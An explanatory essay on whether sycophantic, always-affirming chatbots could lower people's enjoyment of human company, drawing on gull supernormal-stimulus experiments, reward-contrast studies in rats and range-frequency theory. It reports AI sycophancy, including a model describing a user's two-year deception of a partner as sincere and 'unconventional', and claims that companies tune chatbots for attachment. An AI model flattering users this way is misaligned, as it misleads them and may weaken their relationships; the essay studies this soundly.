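# Could always-affirming AI make human company less satisfying?

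## What exactly is the claim?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT tend to side with the person typing, which researchers call sycophancy. Since 2025 several writers have argued that a very agreeable chatbot could act as a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that exaggerates a natural cue and draws a stronger response than the real thing. For example, a bird may leave its own eggs to sit on an oversized fake. With chatbots, the natural cue is the feeling of being understood. They worry that people who get an exaggerated version of this feeling from software may enjoy one another less.

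For example, a woman might quarrel with her sister over who looks after their father at weekends. That evening she describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which replies that her frustration makes sense, that she has done more than her share, and that her sister owes her an apology. Two days later she tells a friend the same story. The friend listens, then asks whether she ever told her sister that she minded.

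The claim is that the woman enjoys this conversation with her friend less than she would have if she had never talked to the chatbot, even if the friend had asked the same awkward question. This goes further than saying that the friend's question is probably less pleasant to hear than the chatbot's reply, which nobody disputes. "Devaluation" here means getting less satisfaction than before from unchanged company.

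### The four steps

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. AI outdoes people on the cues that make company rewarding, such as agreement, patience and attention.
2. People seek it out for that reason (and not just because it is cheap, or awake at midnight).
3. Using it lowers the satisfaction they get from other people.
4. The drop lasts, and it changes what they do.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A chatbot may be more patient than any friend and still attract few people, because most don't much value patience from a machine. Many people may be drawn to it and still enjoy their friends as much as before, just as someone can love restaurant food and still look forward to supper at home. The woman's friend may seem a little flat that evening and be good company again by the weekend. Psychologists would call that hedonic contrast, a passing change in how pleasant something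 feels caused by what came just before. The strong form of the claim requires recalibration, a lasting shift in the standard she judges by. Even a lasting shift might not change what she does, since she could think less of her friends' sympathy and still see them every Thursday.

The claim depends on four steps all holding, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, provided the earlier ones held, would give the whole claim about a 24% chance. Evidence that chatbots are agreeable and popular therefore supports the whole claim less than it might seem to.

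### What counts as sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. By this definition, telling someone she is right when she is right is not sycophancy. But a quarrel between sisters has no correct answer to check against, and it is often hard to say how much agreement the facts support.

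Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoid this problem by testing something narrower, active affirmation, in which the system endorses the user's views and reasoning. They compare it with a neutral system that lays out several perspectives and neither agrees nor disagrees, and they give both systems the same instructions about tone. This separates affirmation from a friendly manner and from the mere absence of criticism, which people easily confuse with it. Always-affirming AI, which validates the user's views, feelings and choices whether or not this is warranted, is the extreme case.

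AI can affirm users without sounding flattering. Stanford University (2026) describes a test in which a user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship apart from money. It never said "you were right", and a reader could mistake the reply for a balanced assessment.

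### Wanting and liking

The second and third steps involve different mental processes, and research on reward has names for them. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, use "liking" for the pleasure an experience gives and "wanting" for the pull towards it, especially when a reminder triggers that pull. They infer liking from reactions such as the lip-licking and tongue movements that a sweet taste produces in both human babies and rats. They infer wanting from approach and effort. The two usually go together, but experimenters can change one without the other. Suppressing dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, reduces a rat's wanting but not its liking. Injecting amphetamine into a small brain region, the nucleus accumbens, makes a rat work harder for sugar when a sugar cue appears, without increasing its signs of pleasure. *Liking, wanting,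 and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016) applies this distinction to drug addiction, describing it as a condition in which wanting grows out of proportion while liking need not grow at all.

Heavy chatbot use is therefore weak evidence about enjoyment. The woman might open the app ten times a day from habit and get little from it. She might also turn to it before her friend, yet enjoy the friend's company as much as ever when they meet. Devaluation means liking people less, which counts of hours or messages cannot establish. Questionnaires are better evidence, but Berridge and colleagues caution that people sometimes misjudge how much they like something when they introspect.

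### Other changes that look like devaluation

Several other things could happen to the woman and her friend that an observer might mistake for devaluation.

The simplest is displacement, in which the chatbot takes up time she would have spent with people. She spends her evenings with it and cancels the Thursday dinner, though she would have enjoyed the dinner as much as ever. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), on young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions (chatbots that play a lasting friend or partner), makes the same distinction. Companions may make the compromise and mutual care of human relationships feel less worthwhile, and they may separately compete for time and attention. Displacement, unlike devaluation, also deprives her friend of an evening's company, because talking to a chatbot doesn't occupy a second person as a phone call does. *Living with AI Companions*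 (2026) points out this effect and suggests that the two processes could reinforce each other, because if people come to seem like hard work, she turns to the chatbot more and sees even less of them.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. A user may stop enjoying a chatbot's praise by the third week, which would count against the claim, since praise she no longer responds to is unlikely to make other company less satisfying. But people also habituate to each other. If her husband has offered the same reassurance for twenty years, it may have stopped comforting her long before she installed the app. Before-and-after comparisons cannot distinguish that kind of habituation from an effect of AI, so a study needs a comparison group.

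Another possibility is that she loses social skill. After months of conversations in which nobody pushes back, she bristles at her friend's question, the friend gets defensive, and she enjoys the evening less because it goes badly. In devaluation, she would enjoy the same company less, whereas here the company itself has become worse, partly because of her. Both would produce the same lower score on a satisfaction questionnaire. But the remedies would differ, because practice might restore a lost skill but wouldn't obviously lower a raised standard.

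Finally, she may change her mind about whom to ask for advice. The next time she falls out with her sister, she consults the chatbot first, but she still sees her friend for films and walks. Katherine Atwell, who studies AI sycophancy at Northeastern University, described roughly this fear in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, saying that people may default to the models rather than talk to one another. This could matter a good deal, because a friend she doesn't consult can't correct her. But it isn't devaluation, because she enjoys her friend's company as much as before. Ibrahim and colleagues rightly measure satisfaction with social interactions, time spent with others and preferred source of advice as separate outcomes, since any one of them could change without the others.

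### How big is a small effect?

Much of the evidence on these questions comes as an effect size called Cohen's d: the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals within the groups are spread). Suppose that two groups rate their satisfaction with friends and family from 0 to 100. The group that used a neutral chatbot averages 70, the group that used an affirming one averages 67, and the standard deviation is 15. Then

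d = (70 − 67) / 15 = 0.2.

By convention, researchers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends a more intuitive measure, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. That chance is 50% when there is no effect and about 56% when d = 0.2, so with an effect that small you can't reliably tell from one person's rating which chatbot they used.

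Lakens also warns against applying the labels rigidly, since an intervention that reliably reduced suicide with a d of only 0.1 would be well worth having. An average drop of 3 points could also mean that everyone lost 3 points, which few would notice, or that one person in five lost 15 and the rest lost nothing. The two cases give nearly the same d but would call for different kinds of concern.

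### Who has made the claim

The supernormal version of the claim comes mainly from the education researcher Punya Mishra. Mishra (2025), in *Supernormal Stimuli*, argues that chatbots amplify the most appealing parts of human interaction ("unconditional positive regard, endless patience, and perfect attentiveness") and leave out the friction. Unlike a plaster egg, a chatbot also adapts to its user, so the exaggeration can become personal. Mishra's follow-up essay, *Irresistible by Design*, presents AI companions as the latest in a series that includes processed food, pornography, television and social media. The first three examples come from Deirdre Barrett's 2010 book on supernormal stimuli. Mishra and Warr (2025), in *Engineered for Attachment*, argue that companies tune their products for emotional attachment because it keeps people using them.

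Nearly all of this is an argument that AI outdoes people on certain cues and that people find it hard to resist. Mishra addresses the later effect on human company in only one phrase, "progressive detachment from authentic human relationships", which comes at the end of a list of possible risks and is hedged with "possibly even". That detachment could come from displacement alone. The argument is by analogy, and we need to test whether the analogy extends to the third step.

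Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has a different worry, which is about social skill. Her commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026) appeared in *Science* alongside the study by Cheng and colleagues, and its one-line abstract states that sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviours. Perry told Scientific American, "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it." She thinks that the more distorted the feedback people get, the less they know how to handle real social life. Myra Cheng, the study's lead author, told Stanford University much the same. Perry could be right even if the woman in the example enjoys her friends as much as she ever did and has only become worse at keeping them.

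*Social Snacks*, an essay from the American research institute Data & Society, compares AI companions to food that comforts without filling. One interviewee, Trevor, jokes about paying twenty dollars a month for a "diet girlfriend". Another, Ariel, suspects that ChatGPT, like junk food, can be designed to make people want more of it. In Berridge's terms, Ariel is describing wanting. The snack comparison is about what AI companionship lacks, and doesn't imply that AI companions make human company less satisfying later.

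Ibrahim and colleagues state the devaluation claim itself most clearly, writing that effortless understanding from AI can "raise the bar against which human relationships are judged". *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), on romantic relationships with conversational AI, similarly describes some users for whom the AI became a benchmark that no human partner could consistently meet. This claim requires less of a chatbot than Mishra's does, because the chatbot wouldn't have to be better than a good friend to raise the bar. It might be enough to come close, with no effort from the user and at any hour.

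### The opposite expectation

Many users don't expect AI companions to make human company less satisfying. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a 41-year-old user of Replika, a companion app, described it as "more like a complement than a competition". Another user, aged 25, wanted to keep both a human partner, for excitement and unpredictability, and an AI partner, for stability. Sara Megan Kay, who blogs about her Replika husband, said in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), "We're lonely, not stupid." These statements are good evidence of what people intend, but weaker evidence against this effect, because nobody can observe how much they would have enjoyed their friends without the chatbot.

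Kay's loneliness raises a better objection. AI can't devalue human company for someone who has none. Data & Society, despite its doubts about social snacks, grants that for many users the alternative to an AI companion is isolation. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also accepts that companions might benefit people substantially, and calls its account of how the harms arise speculative.

A more hopeful argument is that chatbots give people practice for real relationships. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* identifies this as part of the industry's implicit promise. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) offers some support, citing people who use a companion to rehearse ways of coping and say that it helps them stay steady around others. How much this helps depends on what they practise. Someone who struggles to put a grievance into words can rehearse that with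 almost any chatbot, but one that always agrees gives no practice in hearing that you may be partly at fault. The practice argument is therefore a better defence of chatbots in general than of the always-affirming kind.

Still, it predicts that the woman, having voiced her complaint on the first evening, will arrive calmer, find her friend's awkward question easier to take, and enjoy the conversation more than she otherwise would have. The devaluation claim predicts that she will enjoy it less.

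## What is a supernormal stimulus, and what did the animal experiments show?

A herring gull feeds its chicks by bringing up half-digested food. The chicks prompt it by pecking at its bill, which is yellow with a red spot on the lower half. In the late 1940s, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues tested which features of the parent set off the pecking. They held model heads in front of newly hatched chicks, varied the colour or shape, and counted the pecks.

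Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that gull chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its tip. The rod hardly resembled a gull, yet it drew more pecks than a model of the parent's head. Researchers call an object that triggers a stronger response than the natural one a supernormal stimulus.

Incubating herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese also responded more strongly to eggs of unnatural size or colour than to normal ones. Birds that lay small, pale blue eggs with grey speckles preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots.

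Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the rod result statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison in a closely related species. Ross-Smith hatched 31 chicks in an incubator so that none had ever seen a parent. Each chick saw the models one at a time in random order, about twenty minutes apart, and an observer counted pecks for 30 seconds from the first peck. The rod drew an average of 21.7 pecks and a flat card head drew 17.1, a Cohen's d of roughly 0.7 when estimated from the published standard errors. The effect is real and fairly large, but the ordinary head still drew nearly four-fifths as many pecks as the rod.

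### What made the rod attractive

Ross-Smith then tested the rod's features separately by showing another 22 chicks a plain card head, the rod, and four heads that each had one of the rod's features added.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over plain head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.4 | – |
| Very thin bill | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Bill twice as long | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Three white stripes | 17.1 | 6.7 |
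| Rod (all four features) | 20.9 | 10.5 |

The four separate gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's actual gain of 10.5. So the chicks seem to have responded to the sum of the cues rather than to an overall likeness to a gull, which is why the rod could draw more pecks than a more realistic model.

Most of the gain came from the stripes and the colour. Exaggerating the bill's shape did almost nothing, and in another species it may have reduced pecking. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman counted 20.7 pecks a minute at a long thin bill and 26.8 at a standard one. According to *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, most changes to a familiar stimulus weaken the response and only certain ones strengthen it. Exaggerating a feature of a natural object therefore strengthens the response only if the animal responds to that feature and the change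 goes in the right direction.

It is still unclear what the chicks took the rod to be. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the parent's bill seen from below, where the red spot looks long and narrow. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside of the head, which drew no more pecks than the side view. The rod may also have looked like food, since worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and banded. Ross-Smith cites a 1981 study by Conover and Miller in which chicks made peeping calls at realistic heads but stayed fairly quiet with the rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the rod for food. If they were right, this famous supernormal stimulus drew more pecks because it looked like something to eat, not because it exaggerated the features of a parent.

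### The re-examination of the gull study

Textbooks also cite Tinbergen's gull work for a simpler result, that chicks prefer a red patch on the beak to patches of other colours, but the history of that result is more complicated. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, where Tinbergen had once worked, acquired the original data sheets and cardboard models. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, thinks they may have been found in a set of drawers from Tinbergen's old office.

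In the data that Tinbergen published in Dutch in 1948, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He later suspected that the chicks had grown tired of the red-patched model, which he had shown more often than any other, so he adjusted the figures. A 2009 news report in *Nature*, quoted in Talpa's *The red spot*, says that Tinbergen's later books stopped mentioning the correction. Eventually he described an experiment he had never carried out, in which he had shown every model equally often.

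Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had actually done, red did not rank first. When they showed all the patches equally often, red ranked first and the other colours kept the same order. Tinbergen's hunch was right, but he had presented a corrected result as if he had observed it.

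This dispute was about coloured patches and doesn't affect the banded rod result, but it produced a finding relevant to the claim about chatbots. Showing the chicks their favourite model, the red one, more often caused a disproportionate fall in their interest in it. This is habituation, and it didn't change the ranking of the other models.

### Why exaggeration can work

Natural selection can shape a response only over the range of cues that animals actually meet. A gull that sat on pebbles instead of eggs would leave no young, so selection works against a preference for objects much smaller than an egg. Gulls never met eggs the size of melons, so selection never worked against preferring them. A rule such as "sit on the biggest one" works well enough in a real nest, even though it has no upper limit. Ross-Smith explains that such a preference can stay hidden until someone builds an object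 that reveals it.

Learning can produce the same pattern within one animal's lifetime. In peak shift, an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one doesn't. It then responds most to a third stimulus, which differs from the unrewarded one in the same direction as the rewarded one does, but by more. In the classic demonstration, Hanson (1959) rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres but not at one of a slightly longer wavelength. The birds afterwards pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a wavelength for which they had never received a reward.

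The standard explanation uses two overlapping curves. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking at a 5 cm bar and nothing for pecking at a 4 cm bar. Reward builds up a tendency to peck, strongest at 5 cm and weaker for bars less like it. Non-reward builds up a tendency to hold back, strongest at 4 cm. What the pigeon does depends on the difference (the numbers here are invented):

| Bar length | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
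|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 cm | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| 6 cm | 80 | 15 | 65 |
| 7 cm | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| 8 cm | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The pigeon prefers the 6 cm bar even though it has never received food for it. Compared with the 5 cm bar, the 6 cm bar is a little less like the rewarded bar but much less like the unrewarded one.

Derenne et al. name several researchers who have used peak shift to explain supernormal preferences, including Staddon (1975) in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*. In the case of eggs, natural selection takes the place of training. Objects smaller than an egg are the unrewarded stimulus and normal eggs are the rewarded one, so the animal responds most strongly to something larger than either. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found no difference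 in principle between peak shift and supernormal preferences.

The subtraction model predicts a larger shift when the two training stimuli are closer together. In the example, if the unrewarded bar is 3 cm long instead of 4, the curve for holding back moves one place down the scale, the net response is 85 at 5 cm and 75 at 6 cm, and the shift disappears. *Generalization of color by chickens* found the reverse in chicks trained on colours, where the shift was smaller when the two colours were similar than when they were further apart. Peak shift is well established, but the subtraction model is at best an incomplete explanation of it.

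### When more stops being better

In the pigeon example, the response peaks at a bar slightly larger than the rewarded one and then declines, so the pigeon responds less to an 8 cm bar than to the 5 cm bar it trained on. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes peak shift as a directional but limited preference. Other preferences are closer to open-ended, and the response keeps increasing well beyond the range of stimuli the animal has encountered.

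Ghirlanda and Enquist found that the shape depends largely on how the experimenter changes the stimulus. Some changes rearrange a fixed amount of stimulation, as when a light changes colour without getting brighter. Responses then peak near the familiar stimulus, at a level not much above the response to that stimulus itself. Other changes add stimulation, as when a sound gets louder. The response then often keeps rising, and some novel stimuli draw a much stronger response than the familiar one.

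Real preferences can mix the two. Ross-Smith tested 54 chicks with rods of seven diameters. The average number of pecks rose from 13.3 at 1 mm to 18.6 at both 3 mm and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. Exaggerating a feature too far can also trigger a competing response. Black-headed gulls carry empty eggshells out of the nest, but Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962) found in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L* that very large dummy shells frightened the birds, which interfered with the carrying.

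If people always find more affirmation more appealing, a company can keep making its chatbot more attractive by making it more affirming. If the appeal peaks, a chatbot that goes past that point will start to put people off, and the most attractive one may be only slightly more affirming than a good friend. The gull experiments can't show which is true of AI affirmation, but trials that vary an AI's warmth can.

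### From gulls to people

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, popularized the idea in the 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*. In an article about the book for The Scientist, Barrett argues that human instincts for food, sex and territorial defence evolved for life on the savannah, and that people now manufacture things that exploit them. The examples include sugary drinks, French fries, pornography, stuffed animals with huge eyes, and "diatribes about menacing enemies". Barrett also argues that supernormal stimuli help drive obesity and addiction to television and video games, and that they helped drive the wars of the twentieth century.

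That is a lot for one mechanism to explain. In the gull experiments, researchers could add white stripes to a bill and count the extra pecks, but a war has many causes, and researchers can't remove the diatribes to test their effect. The food examples are easier to test because researchers can vary a recipe and measure what people eat.

The findings from gull chicks may not apply to people, because much of what we respond to is learned, we adjust with experience, and we can notice when something is manipulating us. Barrett accepts much of this, and writes that a "giant brain" lets humans exercise self-control and override instincts that lead them astray.

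Learned responses can also be stronger to an exaggerated stimulus than to a familiar one. Peak shift comes from learning, and Ghirlanda and Enquist found much the same response patterns whether the reaction was learned or inherited. Someone who has learned over the years that being understood feels good and being misunderstood feels bad has had roughly the training that would lead them to prefer a listener more understanding than any they have met.

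A better reason for doubt is flexibility, which even gulls show. In one experiment, Ross-Smith tested 20 chicks that had spent their first day or so in the nest. The heavier chicks, which were probably older, pecked more at a real gull's head and less at a flat card one than the lighter chicks did. Ross-Smith thinks they had most likely begun to learn what their parents looked like. Experience of the real thing may therefore make a crude imitation less attractive within days, though a flat card is a much poorer lure than the banded rod.

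Reflection mainly helps people control what they do. A man who knows that his chatbot flatters him can close the app and call his brother, but he can't decide how much he will enjoy the call. Self-control can therefore help people resist affirming AI, but it does little to keep them from finding other company less satisfying.

### Preferring one thing is not enjoying the other less

The classic experiments measured preference by comparing animals' responses to the exaggerated object and the ordinary one, presented together or one after the other. Devaluation would appear only afterwards, as a weaker response to the ordinary object on its own. A chick's strong preference for the rod therefore doesn't show whether the chick will respond less to its parent later.

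An animal may almost ignore an object when a better version is next to it but respond readily when the object is alone, so a choice test can make the less preferred option look much less appealing than it is. Ross-Smith offered ten chicks two red strips side by side, one plain and one with three white stripes 3 mm wide. The striped strip got 16.3 pecks and the plain one 1.4. A different group of chicks gave 14 pecks to a head with a long, thin, unstriped red bill when it was shown alone. The comparison is rough because the plain strip and the head weren't identical and the two groups of chicks had different histories.

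We should interpret the example of the bird on the plaster egg with the same care. Its own eggs may go cold, which is a serious harm, because it can't sit in two places at once. This is displacement, and we can't infer from it how the bird would treat its own eggs once the plaster one was gone.

A proper test would be to randomly assign chicks to a session with either the rod or an ordinary head, show every chick the ordinary head some hours later, and see whether the rod group pecked less. None of the gull experiments described above did this, but one comparison in Ross-Smith's thesis comes fairly close. Ross-Smith used the same plain card head in several experiments and could therefore check whether the response to it depended on what else the chicks had seen. In the experiment that added the rod's features one at a time, the plain head drew 10.4 pecks. In another, the chicks saw mostly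 supernormal or nearly supernormal objects, since five of the six models had at least three of the rod's four features. The plain head drew 20.1 pecks in that experiment, about twice as many, and the rod's lead over it shrank to 2 pecks, which was not statistically significant.

This is the opposite of what devaluation predicts. Ross-Smith suggests that the highly attractive models raised the chicks' general level of pecking, and that some of this carried over to the plain head. I would not rely on the result heavily, because the two experiments took place on different days, the chicks weren't randomly assigned to them, and the order of models varied, so some chicks saw the plain head before they had seen much else. The result also covers only a few hours, so it can't rule out a slower change. And pecking measures wanting, in Berridge's sense, so we don't know whether the chicks liked anything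 more or less.

More fundamentally, these experiments are a poor guide to devaluation because they exaggerate a cue that normally signals a reward without supplying the reward. The rod never fed a chick, and a plaster egg never hatches, so the animal gets no better reward to compare with the next ordinary one. With a chatbot, the cue and the reward are harder to separate, because feeling understood is pleasant in itself, whatever produces the feeling. The closer animal comparison is therefore a rat that gets used to very sweet water and is then given a weaker solution.

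## Does a strong reward make an ordinary one feel worse?

In the standard version of that experiment, one group of rats gets five minutes a day with a tube of 32% sugar solution. After ten days, the experimenter switches them to a 4% solution, which rats also drink readily, and records how much they lick. A second group gets 4% from the start. Any rat will drink less when its solution becomes less sweet, so the experimenter compares the two groups. If the first group now drinks less than the second, psychologists call the effect successive negative contrast.

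The drop is large. *Taste aversion learning during successive negative contrast* (Boakes, Badolato and Rehn, 2024) cites an experiment by Flaherty and Largen in which rats moved from a 32% solution to a 4% one licked less than half as much as rats that had always had 4%. In another experiment it cites, the time rats spent at the tube fell from about 250 seconds of a five-minute session to 60, then returned to the comparison group's level over the next ten daily sessions. Recovery is often faster. *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?* (Daniel, 2025) gives three to five days as typical for rats, and in *Hypoalgesia Induced by Reward Devaluation in Rats* a weak effect lasted a single session.

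Crespi had found much the same thing in 1942 with rats running down an alley for food. When the reward fell from 256 units to 16, the rats slowed until they were running slower than rats that had only ever received 16, but they later caught up. The slowdown was greatest four to six runs after the change.

### What the rats are reacting to

Part of the response looks like frustration. In *Repeated successive contrast in consummatory behavior with repeated shifts in sucrose concentration*, Flaherty, Becker and Checke (1983) let rats drink in an open box with room to wander. After the sucrose concentration dropped to 4%, the rats licked less than the comparison group, moved around more and reared up against the walls more often.

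Frustration depends on expecting something better, and animals seem to tie that expectation to a place. *Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning* describes animals that had always found 32% sucrose in one place and 4% in another. When both places offered 4%, the animals licked in shorter bursts where they had previously found 32%. Longer bursts are a sign that an animal likes the taste, so burst length is closer to a measure of liking than the total amount drunk. But the effect was slight. It appeared only in the first two minutes, and the animals drank about the same amount in both places.

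There is one exception to the quick recovery. Boakes and colleagues gave rats sugar water for twelve days and then switched them to saccharin, an artificial sweetener. Over the next twelve sessions, they drank less saccharin than rats that had always had it, although the gap narrowed. The team concluded that this probably wasn't a lasting change in how much the rats valued saccharin. In a parallel study, the rats' bursts of licking were short at first but soon recovered, while the amount they drank stayed low. Boakes and colleagues suggest that the rats had initially formed a mild aversion because the new taste came with disappointment. A person might similarly keep avoiding company that once let them down, yet still enjoy it when they had it.

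The effect also varies between species. Daniel failed to produce it in 64 mice using procedures that work in rats. Researchers have found it in starlings, but Boakes and colleagues note that it has been hard to obtain in vertebrates other than mammals. So we can't assume that it extends to people's conversations.

### How people set a standard

Psychologists have two main models of how earlier experiences affect the way people judge a new one. Smith, Diener and Wedell summarise the simpler one, Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, in *Intrapersonal and Social Comparison Determinants of Happiness*. According to this theory, people compare each event with the average of the others they have in mind. An average event feels neutral, and the further an event is above or below average, the better or worse it feels.

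Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister has five conversations with friends and rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10 for feeling understood. The average is 5, so the middle conversation feels neutral. If she then has three chatbot conversations that she rates 8, 8.5 and 9, the average rises to 6.3, and the conversation she rated 5 is now 1.3 points below average.

Helson's theory oddly implies that nobody's life could be more satisfying overall than anyone else's, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this in 1968 by having people turn over cards to win small sums and rate how satisfying each win was. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly near the top of that range, and the other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents, so Helson's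 theory predicts equal satisfaction. But Parducci reports in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment* that the first group's ratings averaged 4.5 out of 7 and the second group's averaged 3.4. The second group's top prize was larger, which made their usual prizes seem poor by comparison.

Parducci's own model, known as range-frequency theory, accounts for this. It treats a judgement as a compromise between two comparisons:

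J = wR + (1 − w)F

- J is the judgement, from 0 (the worst in the set) to 1 (the best).
- R, the range value, is how far up the event lies between the worst and the best. It equals (rating − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
- F, the frequency value, is the share of the other events that are worse. It equals (rank − 1) / (N − 1), where N is the number of events and rank 1 is the worst.
- w is the weight on the range value, between 0 and 1.

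These formulas for R and F follow *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, which estimates w at about 0.5 from the experimental evidence. Smith and colleagues report the same figure from studies of physical stimuli.

### A worked example

Take the middle conversation again, the one that rates 5, and set w at 0.5. Among the five human conversations it lies halfway between the worst and the best, and it beats two of the other four:

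R = (5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.50

F = (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.50

J = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.50

Now add the chatbot conversations at 8, 8.5 and 9. The top of the range rises from 7 to 9, and the conversation now beats two of seven others:

R = (5 − 3) / (9 − 3) = 0.33

F = (3 − 1) / (8 − 1) = 0.29

J = 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.31

Her friend has said exactly the same things, but the conversation scores 0.31 instead of 0.50. The same calculation for all five human conversations gives:

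| Rating of the conversation | J among human conversations only | J with AI conversations added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Her best conversation loses the most, because it is no longer the best of the set. The conversations also become harder to tell apart, as the gap between the 4 and the 6 shrinks from 0.50 to 0.31. Yet the average over all eight conversations, including those with the chatbot, rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53. A researcher who asked only how satisfying her conversations were in general would miss the loss.

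The score would fall even if the three chatbot conversations only matched her best human one, at 7 each. R would stay at 0.50, but F would fall to 0.29, giving a score of 0.39. This supports the version of the claim in which a chatbot raises people's standards just by being good and always available. More use also lowers the score, to about 0.20 with thirty chatbot conversations between 8 and 9 instead of three.

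She might not notice the downside, either. Parducci describes a computer game in which players could choose between sets of outcomes, and they regularly got worse at it with practice. One reason, Parducci suggests, is that a new high is rewarding immediately, while the disappointment comes later, when the player gets the old outcomes again.

The model fits ratings of many things, including lifted weights, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of facial expressions. But a rating can change without the experience changing. A furniture mover may start to call a 20-kilo suitcase "light" because he now uses the word differently, even though the suitcase feels the same to him. Parducci acknowledges that the conclusions about happiness depend on the ratings accurately reflecting what people experience.

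The model also has no term for time. J depends on which conversations are in the set, but the equation doesn't specify how long a chatbot conversation stays there.

### When people don't compare

The calculation assumed that the woman puts her friends and the chatbot in one set. If she instead groups the chatbot with things like her diary or a search engine, the relevant set is still the five human conversations, and the middle one stays at 0.50.

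People enjoy an ordinary thing more after a better one if they see the two as different kinds of thing. In *Protection for the good*, Zellner, Kern and Parker asked people how much they liked gourmet and ordinary coffee. The comparison reduced liking for ordinary coffee much less among people who regarded the two as different kinds of drink. In *The Categorization Effect in Hedonic Contrast*, Rota and Zellner (2007) showed people attractive flowers followed by plainer orchids. When the attractive flowers were orchids, both novices and plant experts rated the plain ones lower. When they were irises, only the novices did, because they grouped irises and orchids together as flowers while the experts saw them as different things.

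Coffee drinkers and orchid experts sort things for themselves, so they may differ from other people in ways that also affect their ratings. Experiments that tell people how to sort avoid this problem. Cogan, Parker and Zellner (2013), in *Beauty beyond Compare*, ran three on judgements of faces:

- Moderately unattractive faces got lower ratings when they followed moderately attractive ones.
- When extremely attractive faces came first instead, this effect disappeared.
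- It returned, with the same extreme faces, when the experimenters told people to think of both sets as belonging to one category.

Cogan and colleagues explain that people stop comparing things that seem too different to belong together. (Whether contrast also affects how people see their own partners is a separate and more disputed question.)

This complicates the idea of AI as a supernormal stimulus, which implies that more exaggeration means more harm. If the face results apply to conversation, a chatbot far more understanding than any person might do less damage to people's enjoyment of ordinary company than one that was only somewhat better, because people would stop treating it as the same sort of thing, however appealing they found it.

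It is hard to guess whether people sort chatbots with their friends. A chatbot has no body and no stake in the quarrel with the sister, but it replies in ordinary language, about the same quarrel, on the same phone as the friend's messages. Someone who uses it to draft emails and someone who has given it a name probably sort it differently, and the second person has more to lose. Products that present the chatbot as a friend encourage the same kind of sorting as the instruction in the third face experiment.

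Sorting items into categories also affects how different the ordinary ones seem from each other. The shrinking gaps in the table are called hedonic condensation. Zellner, Mattingly and Parker found less of it when they told people that the better items belonged to another category (*Categorization reduces the effect of context on hedonic preference*). They point out that range-frequency theory predicts this, since a separate category has a smaller range.

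How people acquire the higher standard also matters. Zellner, Strickhouser and Tornow note in *Disconfirmed hedonic expectations produce perceptual contrast, not assimilation* that sampling something better first usually makes the next item seem worse. Labels and advertising usually pull the rating towards what they promised instead. So a person would probably have to use an understanding chatbot, not just hear about one, for their friendships to seem worse.

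### People expect more contrast than they feel

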